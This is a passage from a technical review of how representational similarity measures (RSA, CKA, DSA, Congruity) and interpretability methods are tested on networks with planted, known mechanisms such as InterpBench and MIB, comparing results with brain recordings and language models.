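According to holism, a philosophical version of the reply, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. If so, two systems with the same distances have the same representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the distances depend on the test images, so the same two networks can count as similar on one set and different on another. A further problem is that the networks with reversed shares compute the same variables and use them in the same way, yet on this view their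 representations differ considerably. Holism may be a reasonable account of representation, but it doesn't make RSA a test of mechanism.

A high score can still be useful evidence. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that the network trained on both features looks like the one trained on the easy feature because they do have a computation in common. The score of 0.99 in the first worked case also correctly suggests that the networks share something, but it doesn't show that they share nearly everything. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing a system with RDMs built from clearly stated hypotheses and ranking those hypotheses by how well they match.

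### Correcting for variance

A more ambitious reply is to correct the scores, most simply by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. This works well if the layer holds only the variables the network uses. The networks with reversed shares then score 1, and those that share only the easy variable score 0.5, which is fair because they have one of their two variables in common.

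Most layers hold much more than that. Lampinen and colleagues note that only two dimensions of their network's last hidden layer could matter for its two outputs, so rescaling would mostly amplify noise. Suppose two networks use the same two variables, but each also has 98 directions of unrelated noise. After rescaling, their similarity score is only 2/100, or 0.02. So a correction that ignores variance can distort the comparison more than the bias it removes.

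An alternative is linear regression from one network's activations to the other's, which does better on the worked cases when there is no noise. It predicts the network with reversed shares perfectly, because it can rescale each variable. For the networks with different hard variables, it explains 90 per cent of the variance. These scores rank the two pairs correctly, but 90 per cent still makes the second pair look very similar. The score also depends on what makes up the variance in the predicted network. If an unused variable made up 90 per cent of that variance and the other network lacked it, the score would be 10 per cent however much their mechanisms had in common. In the linear networks Braun and colleagues studied, regression scores depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

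In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) propose removing the irrelevant part first. Their theory formalises the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble each other more. They consider minimal networks, which have no redundant units, and tasks hard enough to need all of a network's units. If a linear map connects the activations of two such networks in adjacent layers, their individual units also match, apart from order and scale.

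They prove that even a perfect match of this kind doesn't guarantee a high RSA score. With E and H in equal shares, adding more and more copies of the unit for E to one network lowers the score towards 0.71, although the function and the set of distinct units stay the same. They therefore split a network's similarity matrix into a core, which comes from the units the function requires, and a remainder, which depends on scale, copies and unnecessary units. Two networks can look alike when compared by their cores even if their remainders make them look unrelated.

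One of the two ways Yamins and Nayebi offer to score the core gives equal weight to each distinct unit the function needs, regardless of the size of its activations or the number of copies. The table applies this method to the worked cases, treating each variable as a unit, and compares the result with the raw score and the score after rescaling every direction.

| Comparison | Correct answer | Raw score | All directions equal | Used variables only, equal votes |
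|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H₁ against E and H₂ | One of two variables shared | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E and H₁ with reversed shares | Same mechanism | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Network with E and H₁ against E alone | Used | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Network with E and H₁ against H₁ alone | Used | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Network with 3E, H and 2U against H alone | Used | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Network with 3E, H and 2U against U alone | Unused | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0 |

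Weighting the used variables equally gives a sensible score in every row. The other method weights each unit by how strongly later layers use it and, in one version, by how hard it is to compute. In the three-variable network, weighting each unit by the size of its activation and output weight would count E three times as much as H, matching their effects on the output, and would still exclude U.

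Both methods get these results by leaving out the unused variable, which an analyst who sees only activations can't do. An analyst who can already identify the used variables has less need of RSA. The correction is still useful for comparing two networks whose weights are available, because it removes differences unrelated to their function.

The proofs also depend on minimality, and Yamins and Nayebi don't establish how close real networks and brains come to it. They suggest that a trained network probably uses much of its width, because larger language models keep improving as developers add data and computing power. They also propose testing whether the corrected scores reduce disagreements between similarity measures in current comparisons of networks and brains, but they haven't done it.

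## Picking the right mechanism from a set of candidates

Neuroscientists often have several models of a brain region and want to know which one matches the recordings best. This is easier than determining whether two systems share a mechanism, because a similarity score only has to be higher for the right model than for the wrong ones. A biased score may therefore do no harm if the bias is the same for every candidate.

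Whether ranking candidates by RSA score picks the right mechanism depends on which candidates are in the set. Suppose the target network uses an easy variable E and a hard variable H₁, with variance shares of 0.3 and 0.7. Candidate A uses the same two variables with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Candidate B uses E and a different hard variable, H₂, also with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula for RSA scores from variance shares gives 0.49 for A and 0.39 for B, so the right candidate ranks first, although 0.49 would be little evidence on its own. But if the set also includes candidate C, which uses H₁ and H₂ with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, C scores 0.84 and ranks above A, even though it doesn't use E.

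### Model recovery

Researchers can check this before they analyse any real data, with a procedure called model recovery:

1. Treat one candidate as the truth and generate data from it, with the number of units, the stimuli and the noise that the real recordings will have.
2. Score every candidate on these data and note which one wins.
3. Repeat this many times for each candidate, using a new implementation each time, and tabulate the winners.

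The new implementations matter because, if the data come from a network that is also a candidate, picking the right one only requires matching a network to its copy. The table below shows made-up results for 100 data sets from each of three candidates.

| Data generated by | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 95 |

The rows show that the method picks A 90 per cent of the time when A is the planted mechanism, but picks B only 55 per cent of the time when B is. A researcher with real data needs the columns, because they know which candidate won but not which one is correct. A won 132 times and was correct in 90 (68 per cent), while B won 66 times and was correct in 55 (83 per cent). So if the three candidates are equally likely beforehand, a win for B is more trustworthy than a win for A, even though the method misses B more often.

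The table applies only when the true mechanism is among the candidates. Some candidate always wins, even if all of them are wrong. Leaving the true mechanism out of the candidate set in some runs shows which wrong candidate tends to win instead, and whether the winning score drops enough to notice.

### Known networks in the brain's place

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a test of this kind on image-recognition networks. They first measured how well various networks predicted recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Very different networks did about equally well, with a standard deviation in scores below 0.03 outside the primary visual cortex (V1). Either the networks were equally good models of the brain, or the scores could not separate good models from bad ones.

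The study used a neural network as the target in place of a brain and compared it with six candidate networks. Three were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), which apply the same small filters all over an image. The fourth, CORnet-S, also has recurrent connections that feed activity back. The other two were a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining features and combining parts of the image. The target had the same architecture and training data as one of the candidates but different random starting weights, except in the case of MLP-Mixer, where the target and the matching candidate were identical.

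Han and colleagues recorded the responses of 3,000 units in each target layer to 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They then scored the candidates with ridge regression, which predicted each target unit from a layer of the candidate, and with CKA.

With regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The most serious error was mistaking ResNet18 for CORnet-S, because a neuroscientist would have concluded that the target had recurrent connections when it had none. CKA ranked the right architecture first for all the targets, but some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the right one was an exact copy of the target. The margin was larger when Han and colleagues recorded every unit in the target.

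The choice of images also mattered. To measure it, they used an identifiability index,

(score of the right candidate − average score of the wrong ones) / (sum of the two).

If the right candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.14. The index was higher for synthetic objects and natural photographs than for images of texture and noise, even in the targets' early layers, although neuroscientists have used texture and noise images to study early visual areas. The texture set had only 135 images and the others at least 3,000, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data. Photographs from the web worked at least as well as those from the collection the networks were trained on, and often better.

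A neuroscientist rarely has a candidate with exactly the right architecture, so a more realistic question is whether the brain does something like convolution or something like a transformer's attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, and left each target's own architecture out of the candidates. The two groups' scores overlapped for almost all target layers, so a researcher who tested only one network of each type could easily have picked the wrong type. With CKA, the groups did not differ significantly for one layer of the convolutional network VGG13, seven of ResNet34 and seven of the transformer ViT-L/16. With regression, they did not differ significantly for three, six and one layers, respectively.

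AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better, and the same was true of other networks. This suggests that today's models already score about as high on brain data as the right model would, so a better model would be hard to identify by its score. It doesn't mean that the brain works like AlexNet, because the two scores come from different kinds of data.

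The experiment tested whether the scores identify an architecture, not whether they identify a mechanism. Nobody planted the variables these networks compute. Two AlexNets with different starting weights may work differently inside, and a ResNet may have learned something very close to what CORnet-S learned. Some of the choices counted as errors could therefore be correct matches between networks that work alike. Checking this would require targets with known intermediate variables.

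### When most of the units are missing

The benefit of recording more units has a mathematical explanation. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that CKA is too low on average when it uses only a sample of the neurons, and that the usual correction for a limited number of stimuli doesn't fix this. If the activity of each neuron is scaled to the same variance, the expected score is roughly the true score multiplied by

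1 / √[(1 + (γₐ − 1)/Qₐ)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)].

Qₐ and Q_b are the numbers of neurons recorded in the two systems. γₐ and γ_b measure how many dimensions each full population's activity occupies. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, γ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals 10 when the variance is spread evenly over ten directions. Two identical populations with γ = 100, with 50 neurons recorded from each, would score about 0.34 instead of 1.

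The target's part of the factor is the same for every candidate, so it lowers all the scores by the same proportion and doesn't change their ranking. The ranking hardly changes if the researcher records every unit of the candidates and they have many units, but it can change if the researcher samples the candidates' units too. Suppose the right candidate has a true score of 1 and γ = 400, and a wrong one has a true score of 0.8 and γ = 50. With 200 units from each, and before applying the target's factor, the right candidate scores 0.58 and the wrong one 0.72.

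Chun and colleagues derived a corrected estimate and tested it on recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two monkeys. They split the electrodes within one brain region into two random groups, which should match perfectly on average. The standard estimates were well below 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the corrected one was close to 1 even with few electrodes. The right answer is rarely known for real brain data, and it is known here only because both groups come from the same region.

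The correction changed how to interpret the models' scores. Image networks matched the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area, less well than they matched V1. But the two monkeys also matched each other less well in IT, with a corrected CKA of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 in V1. Relative to the match between monkeys, the networks were about equally close to both areas.

In the mouse recordings of Bertram and colleagues, 5 per cent of the neurons were enough to give nearly the maximum score. This doesn't contradict the result above, because the loss is small whenever the sampled neurons greatly outnumber the dimensions of the activity.

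### RSA's error rate when the true model is known

Even the true model can't get a perfect score on noisy data, because noise changes the distances and people's brains differ. RSA studies therefore estimate a noise ceiling, a range for the true model's score. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) describes how to compute it. The upper end is the average score of the RDM that fits all the subjects best. No model can score higher, but this RDM also fits the noise in their data. For the lower end, the researcher finds the best RDM for all subjects except one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each subject.

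If the ceiling runs from 0.40 to 0.48, a candidate that scores 0.42 could be the true model, and one that scores 0.25 is missing something that the subjects share. Reaching the ceiling doesn't prove a candidate right, because more data may raise the ceiling above the candidate's score, and two different candidates may both reach it. A score that is only above zero is even weaker evidence, because inputs that look very alike tend to produce similar activity in almost any system.

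Schütt and colleagues tested these statistics on brain scans simulated from one layer of AlexNet, so they knew the true model. Each simulated voxel, the small volume that a scanner measures, averaged the activity of nearby units with random weights. They added the delay of the blood response and measurement noise, then used the statistics to infer which layer had produced the data.

RSA seldom ranked a wrong layer significantly above the true one. This happened in 1.5 per cent of cases when either the subjects or the images varied between simulated experiments, and in 0.3 per cent when both varied and the analysis took both into account. These rates don't measure how often the true layer came first, because an experiment with too little data to find any significant difference also counts as free of error. The task was also fairly easy, since the candidates included the layer that generated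 the data, together with a correct model of how voxels average activity.

When the analysis ignored how voxels average over space or over features, RSA systematically ranked a wrong layer best. Fitting the amount of averaging to the data largely solved this. An RSA result on brain scans therefore tests the candidate mechanism and the assumptions about the scanner together.

### Whether the winner would win on other images

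One candidate may fit better than another only because of the images used in the experiment. Suppose two models fit the brain equally well over all images, but one fits slightly better on the 30 images shown. That advantage appears in every subject, so adding subjects makes it look more certain. Schütt and colleagues simulated this case with two models that were equally good on 1,000 stimuli and an experiment that used only some of them. In tests that allowed only for differences between subjects, the false-positive rate reached 60 per cent with 40 subjects, instead of the intended 5.

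The remedy is to resample the stimuli as well as the subjects and see how much the scores change. Resampling both at once, however, counts the measurement noise three times. If s is the variance due to subjects, c the variance due to stimuli and n the noise, the three possible ways of resampling estimate:

- subjects only: s + n
- stimuli only: c + n
- both: s + c + 3n

The researcher wants to estimate s + c + n. Schütt and colleagues do this by doubling the sum of the first two estimates and subtracting the third, since 2(s + c + 2n) − (s + c + 3n) = s + c + n. With s = 1, c = 4 and n = 2, the estimates are 3, 6 and 11, and the corrected variance is 2 × 9 − 11 = 7. In their simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli.

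A test of RSA on planted networks has to resample the networks and the inputs in the same way.

### A set of implementations in place of one score

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva came closer to a recovery test for mechanisms in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where the candidates are algorithms they wrote themselves, rather than stages of one computation, like AlexNet's layers, or architectures, like Han and colleagues' candidates. Their six algorithms all check whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. Four sort the list and then check the result in different ways. The other two look for repeated numbers, which is enough because a list without repeats must contain all ten. The table shows four of the six algorithms on lists of three numbers.

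| Algorithm | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then check that neighbours differ by the same amount | 1, 1: yes | 1, 0: no |
| Sort downwards, add each position (0, 1, 2), then check that all results are equal | 3, 3, 3: yes | 2, 3, 3: no |
| Sort, then check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd: yes | odd, even, even: no |
| Count how many numbers are smaller than each one, then check for repeats | 2, 0, 1: yes | 0, 1, 1: no |

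Sun and Toneva wrote each algorithm in RASP, compiled it into a transformer and used SIIT to train 100 more transformers to implement it. The trained networks had two to six layers and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions.

Their method, Congruity, estimates whether two networks share a mechanism without anyone having to say what the mechanism is. It needs a distance between networks, for which they use the error left after fitting the best linear map from one network's activations to the other's and back. Each round then goes as follows:

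1. Draw two implementations of the first network's mechanism and two of the second's.
2. Take an implementation of the first mechanism. If it is at least as close to its partner as to an implementation of the second mechanism, add one point.
3. Do the same starting from the second mechanism.

After n rounds with s points in total,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the mechanisms differ and the activations reflect this, every implementation is closer to its partner, which implements the same mechanism, than to an implementation of the other mechanism. Each round then adds two points, so s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If the mechanisms are the same, the partner has no advantage and wins about half the time. Each round then adds one point on average, so s/n and congruity are both close to 1. If the partners win 80 per cent of the comparisons on one side and 70 per cent on the other, s/n is 1.5 and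 congruity is 0.5.

Across the six algorithms, congruity was high between networks that implemented the same algorithm and low between those that didn't. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. An intermediate value for the sorting algorithms is plausible because they share their first step and differ only in the final check. But 0.43 may overstate their similarity. If the average of the four-by-four block includes each algorithm's score against itself, and those scores are near 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24.

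A single similarity score is hard to interpret without scores from other implementations for comparison. Suppose two networks have a similarity of 0.6. If implementations of the first network's mechanism usually score above 0.9 with each other, 0.6 suggests that the second network uses a different mechanism. If their scores range from 0.3 to 1, 0.6 is not evidence either way. The method can therefore handle networks that hold the same variables in very different proportions, provided that the reference set includes such networks.

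The theory behind the method makes the same point. Sun and Toneva define the distance between two mechanisms as the distance between their sets of implementations, and prove under several assumptions that it is at most

κ₁ + κ₂ + d + e,

where d is the distance between the two networks' activations and e collects errors of approximation. κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between any two implementations of each mechanism. A small d therefore guarantees similar mechanisms only if the implementations of each mechanism also resemble one another.

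Adding the points from both sides can hide a difference between the mechanisms. Suppose the implementations of one mechanism are nearly identical, and those of the other are scattered widely around them. Comparisons that start from the tight cluster always add a point, because each implementation there is closest to another of the same mechanism. Comparisons that start from a scattered implementation add none, because it is closer to the cluster than to the other scattered ones. The total is one point per round, so congruity is a perfect 1, even though the comparison from the cluster separates the mechanisms every time. Reporting the two sides separately would reveal the difference.

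The result also depends on whether the 600 networks implement the algorithms they are labelled with. They all solve the task with at least 96 per cent accuracy, but their labels are based on SIIT, not accuracy. Some of InterpBench's SIIT networks failed at least one later check, so each of the 600 would need to be tested with interchange interventions before its label could be treated as correct.

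Sun and Toneva also applied Congruity to ordinary language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in the Pythia models. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten "implementations" by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the published circuit with their outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two.

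That agrees with the published circuits, but it is weaker evidence than the result on planted algorithms. The two families also differ in training data and design, and either could make their activations differ whatever mechanism they use for this task. A better test would compare two models from one family that use different mechanisms, or models from different families that share one. The ten variants of each model also keep its weights, so they cover far fewer ways of implementing a mechanism than the 100 trained networks do.

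### Comparing how activity changes over time

RSA and CKA treat activity as a set of points. In a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back to itself at each step, the mechanism lies largely in how one state leads to the next. Two networks can pass through similar states for different reasons, or follow the same rule through states arranged differently. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, therefore proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules. It has three steps:

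1. Combine each recorded state with several earlier ones, so that the data contain the recent history.
2. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next such combination from the current one. With enough history, a linear prediction can describe even nonlinear changes well.
3. Compare the matrices of the two systems after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

The distance is

d = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖,

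where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. For example, let a system hold two quantities, p and q, and let each step multiply p by 0.9 and q by 0.5. A second system that does this along rotated axes has a distance of 0 from the first. A third that multiplies its two quantities by 0.9 and 0.3 has a distance of 0.2.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks of several types, trained to remember the latest value, −1 or 1, on each of three input channels. Earlier research had found that such networks all solve the task in the same way, with eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distance, which compares the activations themselves, grouped the networks by architecture. The DSA distances between networks were close to zero, and a classifier using them predicted architecture little better than chance.

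For the opposite case, they used three systems whose equations they knew. One settles into either of two states, one can rest anywhere along a line, and one always returns to a single point. They tuned the inputs so that all three followed the same average path. Only DSA separated them, because it used individual noisy runs, and how a system recovers from a small disturbance depends on its equations. The mechanisms in this second test were planted, whereas the evidence that the 240 networks share a mechanism comes from earlier analysis.

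Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared DSA with CKA and Procrustes on simulated chaotic systems mixed with each other and with noise. DSA did slightly better than the other two. As the researchers gradually removed the second system and the noise, the distance should have fallen in a straight line. A straight line explained 99 per cent of the variation for DSA, 97 per cent for Procrustes and 96 per cent for CKA.

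The differences were clearer in trained networks. Guilhot and colleagues used a task made up of simpler ones, such as remembering a choice through a delay and choosing the weaker of two stimuli. Earlier work suggested that networks trained on the whole task should be most similar to networks trained on all its parts, less similar to those trained on some parts, and least similar to untrained ones. With 72 networks in each group, only DSA ranked the groups in this order. It was also the only measure by which networks with more similar activity had more similar accuracy, although this relation explained just 12 per cent of the variation. Because the expected order was a plausible prediction rather than something planted in the networks, the experiment supports DSA but doesn't measure its error rate.

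### Objections to dynamical similarity analysis

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025), which introduces a version of dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) that needs less compute, treats a high score between a recurrent network and recorded neurons as a sign that both use the same computational mechanism. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a high nor a low score justifies a conclusion about whether two systems share a mechanism. They count two systems as equivalent if relabelling the states of one turns it into the other. Formally, the relabelling h must satisfy h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x, where f and g are the update rules of the first and second systems. This means that applying f and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then applying g.

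DSA searches over rotations, but many relabellings are not rotations. For example, a system that multiplies p by 0.9 and q by 0.5 at each step can be recorded using u = p + q in place of p. Each step then gives 0.9u − 0.4q for the first quantity and 0.5q for the second. The system is the same, but the distance between the two matrices is 0.31. A system that multiplies by 0.9 and 0.3 behaves differently, yet its distance from the original is only 0.2, so DSA would rank this wrong candidate above the correct one.

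DSA's usual fitting procedure rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, which would remove this distortion. Godara and colleagues tested nonlinear relabellings, using a smooth curve to relabel the states of a family of simple equations, x → kx(1 − x), whose behaviour ranges from settling at one value to chaos. Their alternative method considers only alignments that some relabelling could produce, and it identified the equivalent systems where DSA did not. DSA can also make the opposite error, because a rotation can align the matrices of some systems that no relabelling can turn into each other.

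The comparison favoured the new method because Godara and colleagues, who wanted to test the principle, gave it a family of relabellings that included the right one. For two trained networks, nobody knows which family to search, and when data are limited and noisy, a family flexible enough to contain every relabelling might also align systems that differ. The objection to DSA holds even if the new method turns out to be impractical.

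According to *InputDSA*, DSA also ignores the inputs that drive a system, so two similar systems may look different because they receive different inputs. This matters for brain regions, whose inputs experimenters can rarely record in full. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that DSA does not distinguish systems that differ only in how noisy they are. It adds that DSA's success on a case with deliberately tuned noise depended on well-chosen settings, such as how much history to include.

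Ostrow and colleagues choose those settings by how well the fitted matrix predicts the activity. This doesn't require knowing the mechanism, but settings that predict well may still rank the candidates incorrectly. A researcher could use a recovery table from simulated systems with known rules to find the settings that pick the right candidate most often, as long as they fix those settings before scoring the real recordings.

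## Applying the results to networks and brains whose mechanism is unknown

An experimenter who forces a network to learn a chosen algorithm knows which algorithm it uses, but the results may not apply to systems that nobody designed, because ordinary training might never produce such a network. Training a network in the ordinary way makes it realistic, but then the experimenter can't be sure that it learned the expected algorithm.

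In a 2025 discussion of InterpBench, one of the people who built it argued that planting reduces many sources of doubt to one: whether the planted network is realistic enough. They argued that better versions of InterpBench could therefore support steady progress. Another participant replied that such research is valuable and the dilemma may be soluble, but that planted networks can't replace ordinary scientific caution. A method may score higher on planted networks only because it copes well with side effects of the planting, whereas a higher score on an image-recognition test usually means a better system.

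### Mechanisms nobody would think of planting

Hiding the answer from the analyst addresses Lindsay's worry that knowing it will steer the analysis, but not her objection to the choice of mechanism. People plant mechanisms they can write down, so the test favours methods that find the simple descriptions neuroscientists already expect. Brains and trained networks could use many other algorithms, most of them unexplored. Lindsay thinks revealing a mechanism that nobody had thought of would be much stronger evidence for a method.

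Her alternative is for the analyst to predict what a particular change to an ordinary trained network will do, then make the change. This experimental check ranks highest in her grading scheme.

This procedure can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but not that one is missing. Suppose a network uses five variables, and an analyst finds two of them with probes and confirms both by intervention. The method has succeeded by Lindsay's standard. An experimenter who knew the mechanism would also know that the method missed three variables, a sensitivity of 40 per cent. A successful prediction also doesn't rule out a different mechanism that makes the same prediction, as the XOR networks showed. An experimenter can plant two different mechanisms in networks and measure how often a method confuses them.

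The two approaches therefore work best together. Experimenters could also plant programs that no person designed, such as those Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted from trained transformers. That would reduce the bias towards familiar mechanisms but still leave out any that RASP can't express.

### How realistic planted networks are

Gupta and colleagues measured the realism of InterpBench's networks in two ways. In one, they compared the output weights of the first feed-forward layer in three transformers that compute the fraction of "x" tokens: one compiled with Tracr, one trained with SIIT and one trained normally. The weights of the SIIT and normally trained networks had very similar distributions, while the compiled network's distribution was quite different. But this comparison covers only one set of weights in one task. Shuffling the weights would destroy the computation without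 changing their distribution, so similar distributions are only weak evidence of similar mechanisms.

For the other measurement, they ran ACDC, the algorithm that removes unimportant connections, on all three kinds of network for 11 tasks. At different settings of ACDC's threshold, they replaced the components it rejected with their average activations and measured the remaining accuracy. As the threshold changed, the SIIT networks' accuracy followed that of the normally trained networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did. SIIT networks are therefore a better stand-in for normally trained networks than compiled ones are. But the normally trained networks were small and each performed a single task, so the result doesn't show that SIIT networks resemble language models.

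As a side effect, planting left the SIIT networks with very small gradients, meaning that a slight change inside the network would barely change the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may come from training the networks until every swap succeeds. The small gradients could explain why two methods that rely on gradients, Subnetwork Probing and edge attribution patching, did poorly on InterpBench. ACDC clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing there (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had been about equally good at finding circuits that people had described by hand. It is unclear whether the gap on InterpBench reflects a real difference between the methods or results from the small gradients.

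The results in *MIB* let us check whether a method's rank on a planted network predicts its rank on an ordinary one. The benchmark includes a planted network and GPT-2 small for the same task, indirect object identification. On the planted network, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the known circuit above a random one from outside it. GPT-2 has no planted circuit to compare against, so its score measures how much the circuits a method finds differ from the full model in their preference for the right name. The table shows scores for five of the ten methods and a random baseline.

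| Method | Planted network (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with activations from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
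| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted network. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between scores on the two networks is about zero. Without exact patching, which was run on fewer examples because it is slow, the correlation is about 0.35. The two scores measure different things, so the disagreement may not come from the networks. Still, the best method on a planted network may not be the best one on a language model.

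### Variables that share dimensions

InterpBench's single-task networks have enough dimensions to represent their few variables separately. Many researchers think that language models use superposition, meaning that they store more variables than they have dimensions.

Suppose a layer has two units and stores three variables, A, B and C, each either on or off. When on, A adds (1, 0) to the activations, B adds (−0.5, 0.87) and C adds (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120° apart. A probe that classifies A as on when the first unit exceeds 0.25 is correct for seven of the eight combinations. It fails when all three variables are on, because their contributions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when all three are off. No probe of any kind could be right in both cases. If the variables are independent and each is on for a tenth of the inputs, the probe is wrong on one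 input in a thousand, but if each is on half the time, it is wrong on one in eight.

Interventions also become less precise. For example, if the base input has only B on and the source input has only A on, copying the first unit's value from the source changes the base activations from (−0.5, 0.87) to (1, 0.87). This turns A on, but it also lowers the signal along B's direction from 1 to 0.25. If the output changes, the cause could be either the added A signal or the weakened B signal.

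RSA has a similar problem, because the formula for its score assumes that each variable has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. A planted network with a separate dimension for every variable is therefore an easy case for all of these methods. Gupta and colleagues propose planting variables in particular directions instead of in whole attention heads, and planting many circuits in each network.

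### Which results carry over

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" for interpretability methods. They argue that if a method can't find the right circuit in such small networks, it won't give faithful results in the largest language models. This is reasonable only if the cause of the failure is also present in ordinary networks. RSA gives more weight to variables with more variance because of how it calculates distances, so it will do so in any network. A probe can succeed on an unused variable because the analyst trains it without reference to the network's output, which is also true for a language model. But a failure caused by unusually small gradients may not occur in other networks.

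Success supports a weaker conclusion. If probes detect 95 per cent of the used variables in small networks without noise, that is a reasonable upper limit on what to expect in a language model, where variables share dimensions and correlate with one another. A method might still exceed that limit by benefiting from some regularity that planted networks lack.

The error rates are harder to apply to other networks. Precision depends on the proportion of candidate variables the network uses, but an analyst can correct for this by estimating that proportion. The false-positive rate also depends on which unused variables the experimenter planted. Suppose a probe flags 95 per cent of unused variables that leave a strong trace in the activations and 5 per cent of those that leave none. If the experimenter planted only the first kind, the measured rate is 95 per cent. In an ordinary network where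 one in five unused candidates leaves a strong trace and the rest leave none, the rate would be 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 5, or 23 per cent.

If probes flag 95 per cent of used variables, they also flag 95 per cent of unused ones in the planted networks, so a positive result there is no evidence that the network uses the variable. In the ordinary network, a positive result would be about four times as likely for a used variable as for an unused one. Experimenters should therefore report a separate false-positive rate for each kind of unused variable. Analysts can then weight those rates by how common each kind seems likely to be in the network they are studying, although the weights will be partly guesswork.

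### Locating variables in ordinary language models

Researchers can avoid the problem of realism by testing methods on ordinary language models, as *MIB* does in a track on locating variables. *MIB* specifies a simple algorithm for a task, and a method has to find where the model holds one of the algorithm's variables. An interchange intervention then tests the proposed location.

For addition, the variable is the carried digit. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If a method has found where the model stores this digit, copying the contents of that place from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. For multiple-choice questions, one variable is the position of the right option. Copying it from a question whose right option is fourth should make the model choose the fourth option in another question, even if that option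 has a different letter, so the test distinguishes position from letter.

The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The fifth row is from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition using the benchmark. The last row and the random baseline are from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026).

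| What the method swaps | Answer position | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at one place | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Selected individual units | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Directions found by DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| DAS with a nonlinear step in training | 81 (94) | not tested |
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |
| Programmable semantic interventions | 80 (91) | 52 (64) |

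Among the benchmark's original methods, DAS did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual units. Several newer methods match or exceed DAS in some cases. The nonlinear version of DAS raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, the same problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted searches. The method in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns its features without information about the variable, then selects the relevant ones, and does better than DAS on a city's continent. In the multiple-choice experiments on Gemma-2-2B in *PLOT* (2026), full DAS was the most accurate method, but narrowing its search first made it about 20 times faster with little loss of accuracy.

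The method in the last row of the table learns from the model's own answers, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers. Its lead over the published DAS scores comes partly from more data and longer training. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same amount of data and training, the two performed about equally well.

None of the benchmark's original methods is a linear probe, so these scores don't measure how well probing works. They do show how hard it is to interpret a poor result when the mechanism is unknown. The best average for the carried digit in Llama is only 54 per cent, though that is well above the random baseline. Either the methods miss part of the variable, or Llama doesn't add by carrying a one as the algorithm does. In a planted network, the experimenter would know which explanation was right.

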